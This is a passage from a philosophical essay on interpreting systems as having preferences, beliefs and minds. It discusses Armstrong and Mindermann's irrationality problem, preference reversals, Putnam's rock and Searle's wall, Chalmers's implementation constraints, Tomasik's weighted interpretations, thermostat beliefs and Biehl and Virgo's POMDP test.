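Oesterheld calls the formula's two probability distributions ultimately subjective. Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. The prior he suggests makes the sums impossible to compute, even in principle. He also sets aside the problem that doubling a utility function doubles its weight when we add up the welfare of several structures, even though the preferences it represents stay the same. An interpretivist can use the formula to measure how well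 a goal fits a structure. But the imaginary chooser already has a goal, so, like Byrne's Ideal Interpreter, it can't be used to explain what having a goal is.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a test that needs no prior. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of a problem in which an agent has to act without knowing everything about its situation. Given a physical system and a particular POMDP, we can check whether the system's internal states behave as beliefs about the hidden facts should, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and the goal. The test gives a yes-or-no answer, so unlike Oesterheld's formula, it doesn't rank interpretations. It also applies only to ideally rational agents, though the paper does not claim that all agents are rational.

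### Preferences and irrationality

Oesterheld's chooser is roughly rational, but people often are not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is a serious problem for an interpreter who doesn't know how irrational someone is.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her *policy* π specifies what she does in every situation. Her *reward function* R scores each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. Her *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her intelligence, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) = π.

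They then assume that the interpreter knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and so can predict everything she will do. Even this knowledge doesn't narrow down what she wants, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. One such planner produces her policy whatever reward function it receives.

Scientists usually deal with too many hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, which is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. The trouble is that some absurd interpretations are very simple. Applied to the woman at the window, they are:

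- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply makes her do what she does.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and is perfectly rational about it.
- She wants, at each moment, *not* to do what she is doing, and always picks the worst option.

Any interpretation that fits her must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces that behaviour. Each of these three adds only a brief instruction to that program, which makes it one of the simplest interpretations that fit her.

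A fourth alternative is more disturbing because it isn't degenerate in this way. On a sensible account, the woman wants to be warm and pursues this fairly well, with some lapses. The fourth alternative reverses her reward function, so that she wants to be cold, and also reverses her planner, so that she pursues the opposite of whatever she wants with the same skill and lapses. The two reversals cancel out, so every prediction stays the same, and the reversed account is at most a couple of minus signs longer.

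Suppose we apply Oesterheld's formula to the bacterium but allow that the imaginary chooser might be perverse. We split the prior of 0.2 equally between a competent chooser who wanted the bacterium to reach sugar and a perverse one who wanted it to avoid sugar. Each hypothesis then has a posterior of about 0.42. The two cancel in the sum for welfare, so under the formula, reaching sugar makes no difference to the bacterium's welfare.

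Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd interpretations are nearly as simple as any, for any programming language that can express operations such as reversal briefly. They conjecture that the interpretation we would call reasonable is more complicated than these. Their reasons are that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, that nobody has found a simple method for producing a reasonable interpretation, and that such an interpretation has to say exactly how large each bias is. For example, it would have to say how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

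These reasons are weaker than the proof. A reasonable interpretation is complicated, but so is human behaviour, so the interpretation may not be more complicated than the shortest program for that behaviour. If brains work by representing goals and planning how to reach them, the shortest program might describe those goals and plans, and the absurd interpretations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. But even this would not rule out the reversed interpretation, which is never much longer than the one it reverses.

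A physicist can also add two cancelling minus signs to any theory, and nobody thinks this undermines physics, because the physicist wants predictions and both versions make the same ones. But someone who wants to help the woman needs to know whether to close the window or open it. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who doesn't know her reward function cannot rule out a large loss. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

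### What could rule out the absurd interpretations

Since people do agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions that do not come from observation. Dennett's interpreter makes one when he assumes that a creature wants what is good for its survival, and Davidson's principle of charity is another. The result supports what both philosophers had argued on other grounds, that an interpreter must assume something about rationality.

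The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* claims that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. We use Dennett's intentional stance to predict what people will do and the preference stance to find out what would satisfy them. The two feel like one because we evolved a capacity for empathy that serves both purposes. A superintelligent machine that could predict us perfectly might conclude that humans are fully rational, and according to the essay it would not be wrong.

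This seems to go too far. Judgements about what people want depend on shared assumptions, but once these are in place, someone who says that the woman wants the window open is mistaken. The essay quotes a reader who objected that simplicity might still distinguish a *physical person* who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome with perverse incompetence, even if it can't distinguish the two abstract descriptions. This objection relies on evidence about how the person works inside, which a policy leaves out.

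Researchers who want computers to learn people's goals have looked for weaker assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's goals, and describes learning how goals lead to behaviour from examples in which the goals are already known. A program that has seen how people travel to known destinations can use this to work out where somebody else is going. This method would rule out the reversed interpretation if the examples were right, but someone has to supply the goals in those examples and assume that the next person resembles the people in them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also considers the case where we already know something about the true reward function, and reports that its analysis of what can go wrong stays largely the same.

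### Preferences that depend on the question

All these methods look for a single ordering behind someone's behaviour. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments suggesting that sometimes there may not be one. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. A typical pair was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
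|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

Participants first chose which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who would rather have the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students in the first experiment (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The reverse pattern, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer, so random carelessness does not explain the results.

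The pattern also appeared when participants played for real money. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment, hoping to show that poor incentives or confusing instructions had caused the pattern, but they found the reversals again.

Someone with such preferences could lose money steadily. Suppose she values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3.75, but prefers the safe bet. A dealer could sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.75. She would end up with no bet and $1.25 poorer.

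Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use different methods for the two tasks. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, but when they choose, they pay more attention to the odds. This explanation does not settle which bet the students really preferred. They may have preferred the safe bet, with the large prize distorting their prices, or the long shot, with a liking for near-certainty distorting their choices. Both accounts combine a preference ordering with a bias and fit the same data, so the experiment is a real example of the problem of separating preferences from irrationality.

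Another possibility is that the students had no preference between the two bets until someone asked. The encyclopedia reports that some psychologists think people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that how they are asked influences the result. The effect of social security numbers on prices also suggests this, since a person's number has nothing to do with how much she values a box of chocolates. If this is right, an interpreter who insists on a single ordering will attribute one that the students do not have. It would be better to say that a student chooses the safe bet and puts a higher price on the long shot.

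People may still have some stable preferences despite the experiment's results, because Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately used bets that were hard to tell apart in value. If the riskier bet had offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $4, the students would surely have both chosen the safe bet and priced it higher, and an interpreter could say without qualification that they preferred it.

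## Whether anything can be interpreted as having a mind

An interpreter may be unsure which bet a student prefers, but she would never attribute a preference between bets to the student's chair. Interpretivists have to explain why not. If having a mind consists in fitting an interpretation that attributes mental states, and every chair and rock fits some such interpretation, then we learn nothing about the student by saying that she has a mind.

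The worry is sharpest for functionalists who think that a system has a mind because it runs the right program. They need an account of what it takes for a physical system to run, or *implement*, a program. The simplest account, described in *Computation in Context* (2024), requires only a mapping from the system's physical states to the program's states under which the two change in step. This account suits many kinds of computer, but it doesn't limit the mapping. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Ian Hinckfuss pointed out in the 1970s that we can treat a bucket of water sitting in the sun as having the functional organisation of a human being if we group its states suitably.

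### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam turned this idea into a theorem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B:

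1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
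4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.
5. Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If running such an automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have that mind.

John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that runs in the brain. He said that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce certain physical effects, whereas a computer only needs states that we can count as 0s and 1s.

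Tomasik's example shows how much the mapping has to contain. He considers a small Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If it uses only three squares of tape, five numbers describe it at any moment: the three symbols, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. He then takes five gas molecules at three moments and stipulates what each molecule's position means at each moment. For example, the third molecule's position at one moment, (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), means that the third square contains a 0. Under these fifteen stipulations, the gas has gone through three stages of the program. Someone would have to see where the molecules went next and write five more stipulations to get a fourth stage.

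### Several good readings of one machine

The gas example is a trivial interpretation, because the mapping does all the computation. But a machine can also have several nontrivial interpretations. Suppose a machine receives 0001 and 0001 and produces 0010. In ordinary binary, this is 1 + 1 = 2. If we read the digits from right to left, the machine has turned 8 and 8 into 4. If we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13.

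Watching the machine do more sums would not tell us which reading is right. If it is a four-digit adder that drops any final carry, the swapped reading also follows a simple rule: add the two numbers, add one more, and subtract 16 if the total is 16 or above. Both readings apply one short scheme to every input and never fail. A restriction that excludes the gas molecules need not resolve this indeterminacy. Seeing how a larger system uses the numbers usually helps.

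In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) points out that we also choose which features count as inputs and outputs, and where the system ends. In his example, a blind user types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the question from the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For this user, the relevant system is the laptop and robot together, but for someone else it might be just the laptop. Percy argues that there is no physical reason to prefer one boundary over the other.

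### Restrictions on the mapping

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* reports that defenders of computational theories of mind have generally tried to restrict the mapping. (The philosopher Schweizer instead keeps the simple account of implementation and rejects the kind of computational theory that it threatens.)

One obvious restriction is simplicity. A computer's designers use the same rule for turning voltages into 0s and 1s throughout the machine, whereas interpreting Tomasik's gas requires a separate rule for every molecule at every moment. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that by Putnam's logic a list of whole numbers could implement any program, since we could pair the first step with 1, the second with 2, and so on. But somebody would have to run the program elsewhere to write down the pairing, so the computation does not happen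 in the list. One reader replied that this argument excludes some interpretations without showing how to interpret computation objectively, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong.

Chalmers instead requires the change to be *reliable*, meaning that the system would go from *a* to *b* however it came to be in *a*. The rock happened to move from *a* to *b*, but a slightly different breeze might have put it in a state that belongs to neither. Putnam argued that the rock's being in *a* determines that it will next be in *b*, but he took as given every outside influence on the rock in the meantime.

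He also requires counterfactual robustness, which means that the interpretation would still have fitted if the inputs had been different. Tomasik illustrates this with a program that has two branches. If there is wind in London, Santa Claus should appear in New York, and if there is no wind, the Earth should go round the sun. On a windless day the world matches the program, but it would not have matched if there had been wind, because Santa would not have appeared.

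The rock fails both requirements, but Chalmers shows that it could meet them quite easily. It needs a *clock*, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever of its many settings it has. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's successive states to the automaton's actual run. If this run misses some of the automaton's states, we map the clock's states with the dial at 2 to a run that starts from one of the missed states, and so on until every state is covered. For every state of the automaton, there is now a state of the rock that would reliably lead to the right successor. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain a clock, and marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

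He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because they can follow only one path from each starting state. An automaton with inputs can branch, and Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement every automaton of this kind. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs for an automaton implements it. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, because nothing inside the system would matter. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, summarises the general charge as a dilemma in which a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

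Putnam's mapping fails again because it covers only the inputs the system actually receives. This time, adding a dial and a record of all the inputs so far repairs it. Chalmers finds the result troubling. He compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements the second machine's automaton, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

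He solves this by describing a system as many interacting parts. In what he calls a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each overall state is a list of the states of separate components, and the rule specifies how each component's next state depends on the others. Each component must correspond to a different region of the physical system, and the rule must hold for every combination of their states, including those that never occur. Putnam's trick still works, but only if every component records the previous states of all of them. A system with three components would triple in size at every step, which no rock does, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

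Chalmers thinks even such an enormous system should not count as an implementation, but he leaves open how to exclude it. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may store the same component in different places at different times.

These restrictions are a good answer to Putnam, but Searle had expected something like them. He thought a tighter definition could probably stop walls from running WordStar, but that we would still be assigning computational states to the physics rather than discovering them in it. Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose between descriptions, since one computer can run several programs at once, but he says each description is objectively accurate or inaccurate. Interpretivists can say the same about attributions. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two sufficiently sophisticated programs would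 have two minds, whereas Shagrir takes such cases to undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind.

### Branches that never run

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that counterfactual robustness cannot matter to experience. Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program meets Chalmers's standards and supposedly gives it experiences. R1 looks at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. Wherever the program could branch, we delete a branch it does not take. The computer never reaches the deleted code, so after each deletion the robot does exactly what it did before. Eventually we have R2, which follows a single fixed series of steps. Anything that counts steadily, such as a car's milometer, could match that series under Putnam's mapping.

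If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, then at some point the experience faded or stopped because we deleted code that was not running. Bishop finds this incredible. But if R2 has the experience, so does every rock. He concludes that functionalism fails because it implies that too many things have experience.

Chalmers objected that R2 no longer responds to its input and is only a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that R1 could stop responding too. If the link to its camera broke so that its memory always held the image of a red square, it would report red whatever was in front of it. Its program would be unchanged, so presumably its experience would be too. This answer is weaker than the original argument, because the broken robot would still report green if its memory held the image of a green square, and R2 would not. Chalmers makes a similar point about someone who is blind,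 deaf and paralysed, whose visual cortex would still respond if something stimulated it.

Unused branches plausibly matter for beliefs. R1 can tell red from green, while R2 would still say "red" if the square were green, so we have reason to say that R1 believes the square is red and that R2 does not. Similarly, what Byrne's walker would have told a hunter helps to show that he believed there was a rabbit in the grass. Bishop's argument is harder to resist for feelings, because what someone feels now does not seem to depend on code that would have run in other circumstances. Tomasik shares this concern, and treats robustness as one reason to take an interpretation more seriously, but not as a requirement.

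### Weighting every interpretation

Tomasik's own proposal is to keep all the interpretations and give each one a weight. He uses this to say how much a physical system p matters morally:

value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c(p, i))

Here c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under interpretation i, V is the moral value of that computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation. We add up the weighted values for all interpretations, and the weights for any one system sum to 1. To ask which emotion a system has, we can replace V with a measure of how closely the computation matches an emotion such as joy or fear.

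An interpretation's weight, w, can increase with its simplicity, reliability and counterfactual robustness. To account for simplicity, Tomasik suggests making w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical system into a description of the computation at each step. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an interpretation that needs 100 more bits than another gets less than 10⁻³⁰ of the other's weight.

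Tomasik concedes that this strongly favours very simple computations. An automaton that only moves from a first state to a second is one example. If we call everything before noon the first state and everything afterwards the second, every rock and brain robustly implements it. Computations that run for only a few steps are also favoured, because even a contrived mapping for them is short. Tomasik suggests that such computations may have so little value that they don't dominate the total. If they do dominate, we could accept that they matter most, which would support his suspicion that suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh everything else.

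This is harder to accept because the formula's weights for each system add up to 1, so simple interpretations also reduce the weight of complex ones in the same brain. Suppose it takes 50 bits to interpret a brain as the two-state automaton and 10,050 bits to interpret it as a person's mind. The second interpretation then gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the first, so the person would hardly count unless V gave her mind an astronomically high value.

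To find out whether a rock has a mind, we can instead choose one computation, such as whatever a dog's brain does, and compare how long a mapping must be to find that computation in the dog and in the rock. This doesn't require dividing a fixed weight among all the rock's interpretations. But length alone is not enough, because a program that calculates the digits of π can be very short. A short mapping could "find" that calculation in a rock by ignoring the rock and running the program itself. Manheim's point about where the computation takes place suggests that we should also count how much computing the mapping does.

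Tomasik also considers treating the weights as probabilities, as if some computation had generated the physical system and we were inferring which one. He says that with enough data, the most probable computation might just be the laws of physics applied to every particle. This would describe a brain correctly, but at a lower level than functionalists were looking for.

### Beliefs and goals for every system

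Putnam's argument is about programs, but *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a related result about beliefs and goals. Requiring counterfactual robustness can't rule out this result, because the paper's description of a system already includes how it would respond to every possible series of inputs.

One approach represents a system by its outward behaviour. At each step, the system receives an input and produces an output, possibly at random. An interpreter then imagines an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. The environment represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs may be false. The event represents its goal. Attributing these beliefs and this goal to the system is permissible if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment.

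Every system has some permissible attribution. For example, the interpreter can imagine an environment in which the chance of success is the same whatever the system does. This attribution says nothing about what the system will do, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when an attribution fits only one possible behaviour. They prove that a system has an attribution of this kind if and only if its behaviour is deterministic:

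- Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. If the mixture is the best possible, each behaviour in it is equally good, so the mixture is never the only best one.
- For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment in which the system must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success for ever.

Under the second kind of attribution, a thermostat believes that it will fail permanently if it ever switches the heating on or off at a different temperature. This resembles the degenerate interpretation in which the woman at the window always wants to do exactly what she is doing. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to distinguish agents from other things by special features of their behaviour.

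Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gets a different result for systems with limited abilities. It uses a problem from game theory about an absent-minded driver who must take the second exit to get home but can never remember whether he has passed the first. If he follows a fixed rule, he takes the first exit or none at all, but if he tosses a coin at each exit, he has a one in four chance of getting home. Among drivers without memory, one who behaves randomly can therefore do better than all the others.

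The theorem is much weaker than Putnam's claim. Putnam said that every system without inputs implements every automaton of the same kind, whereas McGregor and colleagues show only that every system has at least one permissible attribution of beliefs and goals. Many combinations remain impossible. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating in a cold room cannot be interpreted as wanting warmth while believing that heating makes rooms colder.

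The theorem also does not show that all permissible attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework cannot yet rank them. They doubt that saying a real agent believes it must act exactly as it does would often help to explain the agent. Such an attribution fails Dennett's standard of compression, because stating the belief requires listing the behaviour.

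### The table in the block of marble

Tomasik answers the triviality arguments with a parody. Any large enough block of marble contains the shape of a table, which we can pick out by imagining a sculptor's cuts, so someone could argue that being a table has nothing to do with structure. We would not conclude that every block is a table or that the word "table" is meaningless. Some things are much more naturally described as tables than others, and Tomasik thinks the same is true of computations and minds. He adds that identity theorists have a similar problem, since someone using a contrived enough mapping could find the structure of firing C-fibres in a piece of muscle.

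The parody shows that a concept can be useful even if a strange enough interpretation would apply it to anything. It also suggests that the strange interpretations lack practical use. The marble contains a table-shaped region, but nobody can slide a chair under it or carry it into the next room until somebody cuts it out. Tomasik proposes a similar test for minds. If a model of a dog's brain shows thirst signals, we can predict that the dog will go to its water bowl. If somebody maps the dog's brain onto the molecules of a wall and concludes that the wall is thirsty, we learn nothing about where the molecules will go next.

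A critic can accept this for beliefs and desires, which we attribute largely to predict what things will do, and still reject it for feelings. The parody relies on some descriptions being more natural than others. For tables, it hardly matters if the distinction between natural and unnatural depends partly on our interests. Chalmers thought the distinction had to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He chose not to object that Putnam's states *a* and *b* are unnatural, because he could find no objective distinction that would support the objection. Tomasik allows the distinction to depend partly on our interests for minds as well. He says that your wall may contain traces of your present thoughts, and that how far you count them as yours is up to you.

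Percy objects that if consciousness depended on an observer, one person's perspective could change whether another person is conscious. The observer would also have to be conscious, which starts a regress. Interpretivists can stop the regress as they do for belief, by requiring only that a system be interpretable. The first objection is harder for them to answer if how good an interpretation has to be depends partly on our interests. It seems harmless to say that the rock on the beach is a table only by the picnickers' standards, but someone with a toothache would not accept that she is in pain only by somebody's standards. Tomasik replies, as Brian did to Alice about her table, that there is no extra property. The critic thinks there is one in the case of consciousness, and an analogy with tables cannot show that she is wrong.

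## Why attributions are clearer in richer systems

People in the office would soon agree on what the woman at the window wants, but people who know exactly how a thermostat works still disagree about what it believes, or whether it believes anything.

### What a thermostat believes

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. He allowed it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because those are our words for one of its states.

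In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle calls McCarthy's view his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. He recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting these three beliefs in reply.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he thought attributing beliefs to thermostats could be useful. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. He also pointed out that the same three beliefs can be attributed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

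Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants is justified when it brings out patterns that a chemical explanation would miss. A fox that digs, stalks and waits beside a burrow does three physically different things, but it thinks each will get it food. The case for attributing thoughts and wants to a single thermostat is weak by this standard, because the thermostat only flips one switch, always for the same physical reason. McCarthy's case is stronger for thermostats as a class.

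In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) playfully credited the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, including that the boiler is on. McCarthy had said it has no beliefs of that kind. Nothing about the thermostat shows whether Dennett or McCarthy was right.

Dennett then argued that even the belief "the room is too cold" is too specific to attribute to the thermostat. If we connected the same mechanism to a different sensor and switch, it could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F. It has too few connections to the world for F to mean "cold".

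### Adding eyes, ears and errands

Dennett next imagines giving the thermostat more connections. He doesn't return to the water tank as he does so, but we can work out what each addition would require if the device were really keeping track of a tank:

1. *An eye* that can tell when people in the room are huddled and shivering. Something about the tank would have to look like shivering people whenever the water was low.
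2. *An ear*, so that people can tell it how cold the room is. Their complaints would have to coincide with low water too.
3. *Some geography*, so that it expects cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The tank would have to run low in that city in that month.
4. *Errands.* It chooses a fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Burning fuel would have to fill the tank, and sealing gaps round the windows would have to keep it full.

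A tank that met all these conditions would have to behave almost exactly like a room in a cold city. Each addition also gives the device's internal states more causes or effects. It can now conclude that the room is cold from what it sees, what it hears or the date, and this conclusion can lead it to order fuel or check the windows. Dennett says the number of fitting interpretations shrinks until, "practically (but never in principle)", only one is left.

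The constraint works in both directions. If we hold the enriched device in one state, it works properly only in very specific surroundings. If we let its state vary and move it somewhere else, its sensors detect the change and it adjusts. A simple thermostat moved from a room to a tank keeps switching as before.

Even a person's internal organisation doesn't fully determine what their beliefs are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that matches ours in every detail, except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If somebody swapped you with your double, you wouldn't notice. So when you believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about the boiler in your cellar and not its twin because you live with the first one. Likewise, a thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler only because a wire connects it to that boiler. But a thermostat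 would also work in very different settings, while you would notice being moved to almost any world that wasn't a near-perfect copy of yours.

A critic could accept all this and still deny that the simple thermostat has beliefs. The additions show how the *content* of a belief becomes more definite, but they don't prove that the simple thermostat had a belief. Dennett replies that there is no magic moment at which the device starts to represent the world, only a very large difference of degree. His reply relies on his view that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Someone who rejects that view can still use his argument to explain why we can say so precisely what people believe.

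### Reading a reward code

An example from Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering shows how behaviour can rule out interpretations. An agent that learns from rewards takes the same action three times and receives the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111. It takes the action three more times and receives 1111, 1011 and 1000. After that, it avoids the action.

Computers use several codes for whole numbers. In *two's complement*, a 1 in the first place counts as −8. In *sign and magnitude*, it is just a minus sign. In an unsigned code, it counts as 8. The signals therefore have these values:

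| Signal | Two's complement | Sign and magnitude | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1111 | −1 | −7 | 15 |
| 1011 | −5 | −3 | 11 |
| 1000 | −8 | 0 | 8 |

Under both signed codes, the agent continues the action while it is rewarded and stops when the rewards stop. Under the unsigned code, it stops just after the rewards have increased. We could explain this by adding that the agent had had enough or had found something better, but that would make the interpretation longer. Tomasik concludes that a signed code is more plausible, though he does not claim to have ruled out the unsigned one. He also assumes that the code stays the same throughout, since an interpretation in which it changed would have to specify when and how.

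These six signals don't distinguish between the two signed codes. The agent's behaviour would also make sense if the signals were unsigned *costs*, because the average cost rises from about 5 to about 11 just before it stops. More behaviour would help distinguish these interpretations. If the agent chooses an action that gives 0111 over one that gives 0011, the signals are probably not costs. Suppose it also repeats any action whose rewards add up to more than zero. An action that gives 0011 and then 1111 has a total of 2 in two's complement and −4 in sign and magnitude, so we can distinguish the two codes by seeing whether the agent repeats it.

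Physical quantities need to be interpreted in context, just as binary digits do. Tomasik imagines a computer that schedules its tasks by counting little balls. Seven balls might mean seventh place in a queue, task number seven, or seven seconds since the last task ran. We have to look at how the rest of the system uses the number to find out which.

### Ciphers and crosswords

McCarthy compared attributing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, a message in which each letter stands for another. Solvers can't prove that their solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. Dennett borrowed the comparison to explain why rival interpretations of human beings are so rare.

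Information theory gives a rough estimate of how quickly the alternatives disappear. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair up the letters of the alphabet. English is so repetitive that each extra letter in the message eliminates about eight in nine of the wrong pairings that still produce readable text. After about 28 letters, probably only the right one is left. Even then, if the message contains no Q or Z, the solver won't know which symbols stand for them. An interpretation of a person can similarly leave open questions that nothing in her life bears on.

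Dennett has also used crosswords to make this point. Several words may fit a clue, but each crossing word rules some of them out, so a solver who has filled in most of the grid rarely has much choice left. He composed a small crossword with two complete solutions to show that crossing words do not guarantee a single answer. Such puzzles are hard to make, and presumably harder as the grid grows.

Both comparisons are misleading in one respect. A cryptogram has a right answer even when the message is too short for anyone to find it, because its sender meant one thing. Interpretivists don't think a short stretch of behaviour has a hidden right answer. If nothing the thermostat does or could do favours "too cold" over "too low", they say it has neither belief.

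### A formal version of the constraint

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo state exactly how a machine's internal states limit what we can say it believes. An interpretation consists of a model of a world with hidden states, a goal, and a map ψ from the machine's internal states to degrees of belief about the hidden states. Suppose the machine is in state m, performs action a, receives input i and moves to state m′. The model includes a probability κ(h′, i | h, a) that a world in hidden state h will then move to h′ and produce that input. The machine's new beliefs must be those that Bayes' theorem requires:

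ψ(h′ | m′) ∝ Σ κ(h′, i | h, a) × ψ(h | m)

The sum is over every hidden state h, and ∝ means we scale the results so that the new beliefs add up to 1. The machine's outputs must also be the best ones for the goal, given its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for the system together with the problem it solves, not for the system alone.

For example, suppose a device has to judge whether the day outside is cold or mild. At dawn both are equally likely, the weather lasts all day, and each sensor reading is right four times out of five. The device stores only one number, the number of cold readings minus the number of mild ones. These beliefs fit it:

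| Number stored | Belief that the day is cold |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 |

Each new reading changes the number by one, and the belief changes in accordance with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that, given the goal, leaving the house unheated on a cold day is ten times worse than heating it on a mild one. The device should then heat the house unless its belief that the day is cold is below 1/11, which happens once the mild readings lead by two. If it does this, it passes the test.

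A simpler device that remembers only the latest reading fails, because its belief should be 0.80 after one cold reading and 0.94 after two, but it is in the same state both times. We can still interpret it as operating in a world where the weather changes at random before every reading, since earlier readings would then be uninformative. The counting device's memory rules out this interpretation, because the device can reach the number 1 after either a cold reading or a mild one.

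The test requires exact updating. A counter that stuck at 10 would fail on this interpretation, although its belief would already be 0.999999, and no animal is likely to do better. The test can also be too easy, because any machine solves a problem that has only one hidden state and rewards every action equally. We therefore learn about a system from which demanding problems it solves.

The test also ignores the system's actual surroundings. Biehl and Virgo do this deliberately, to allow for an agent that reasons consistently from a false picture of the world. But the calculations would be identical if we replaced "cold" and "mild" with "low" and "full". To say that the device's beliefs are about the weather, we have to add its connection to a particular place, which Dennett's argument includes.

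### Complex systems that are not rich

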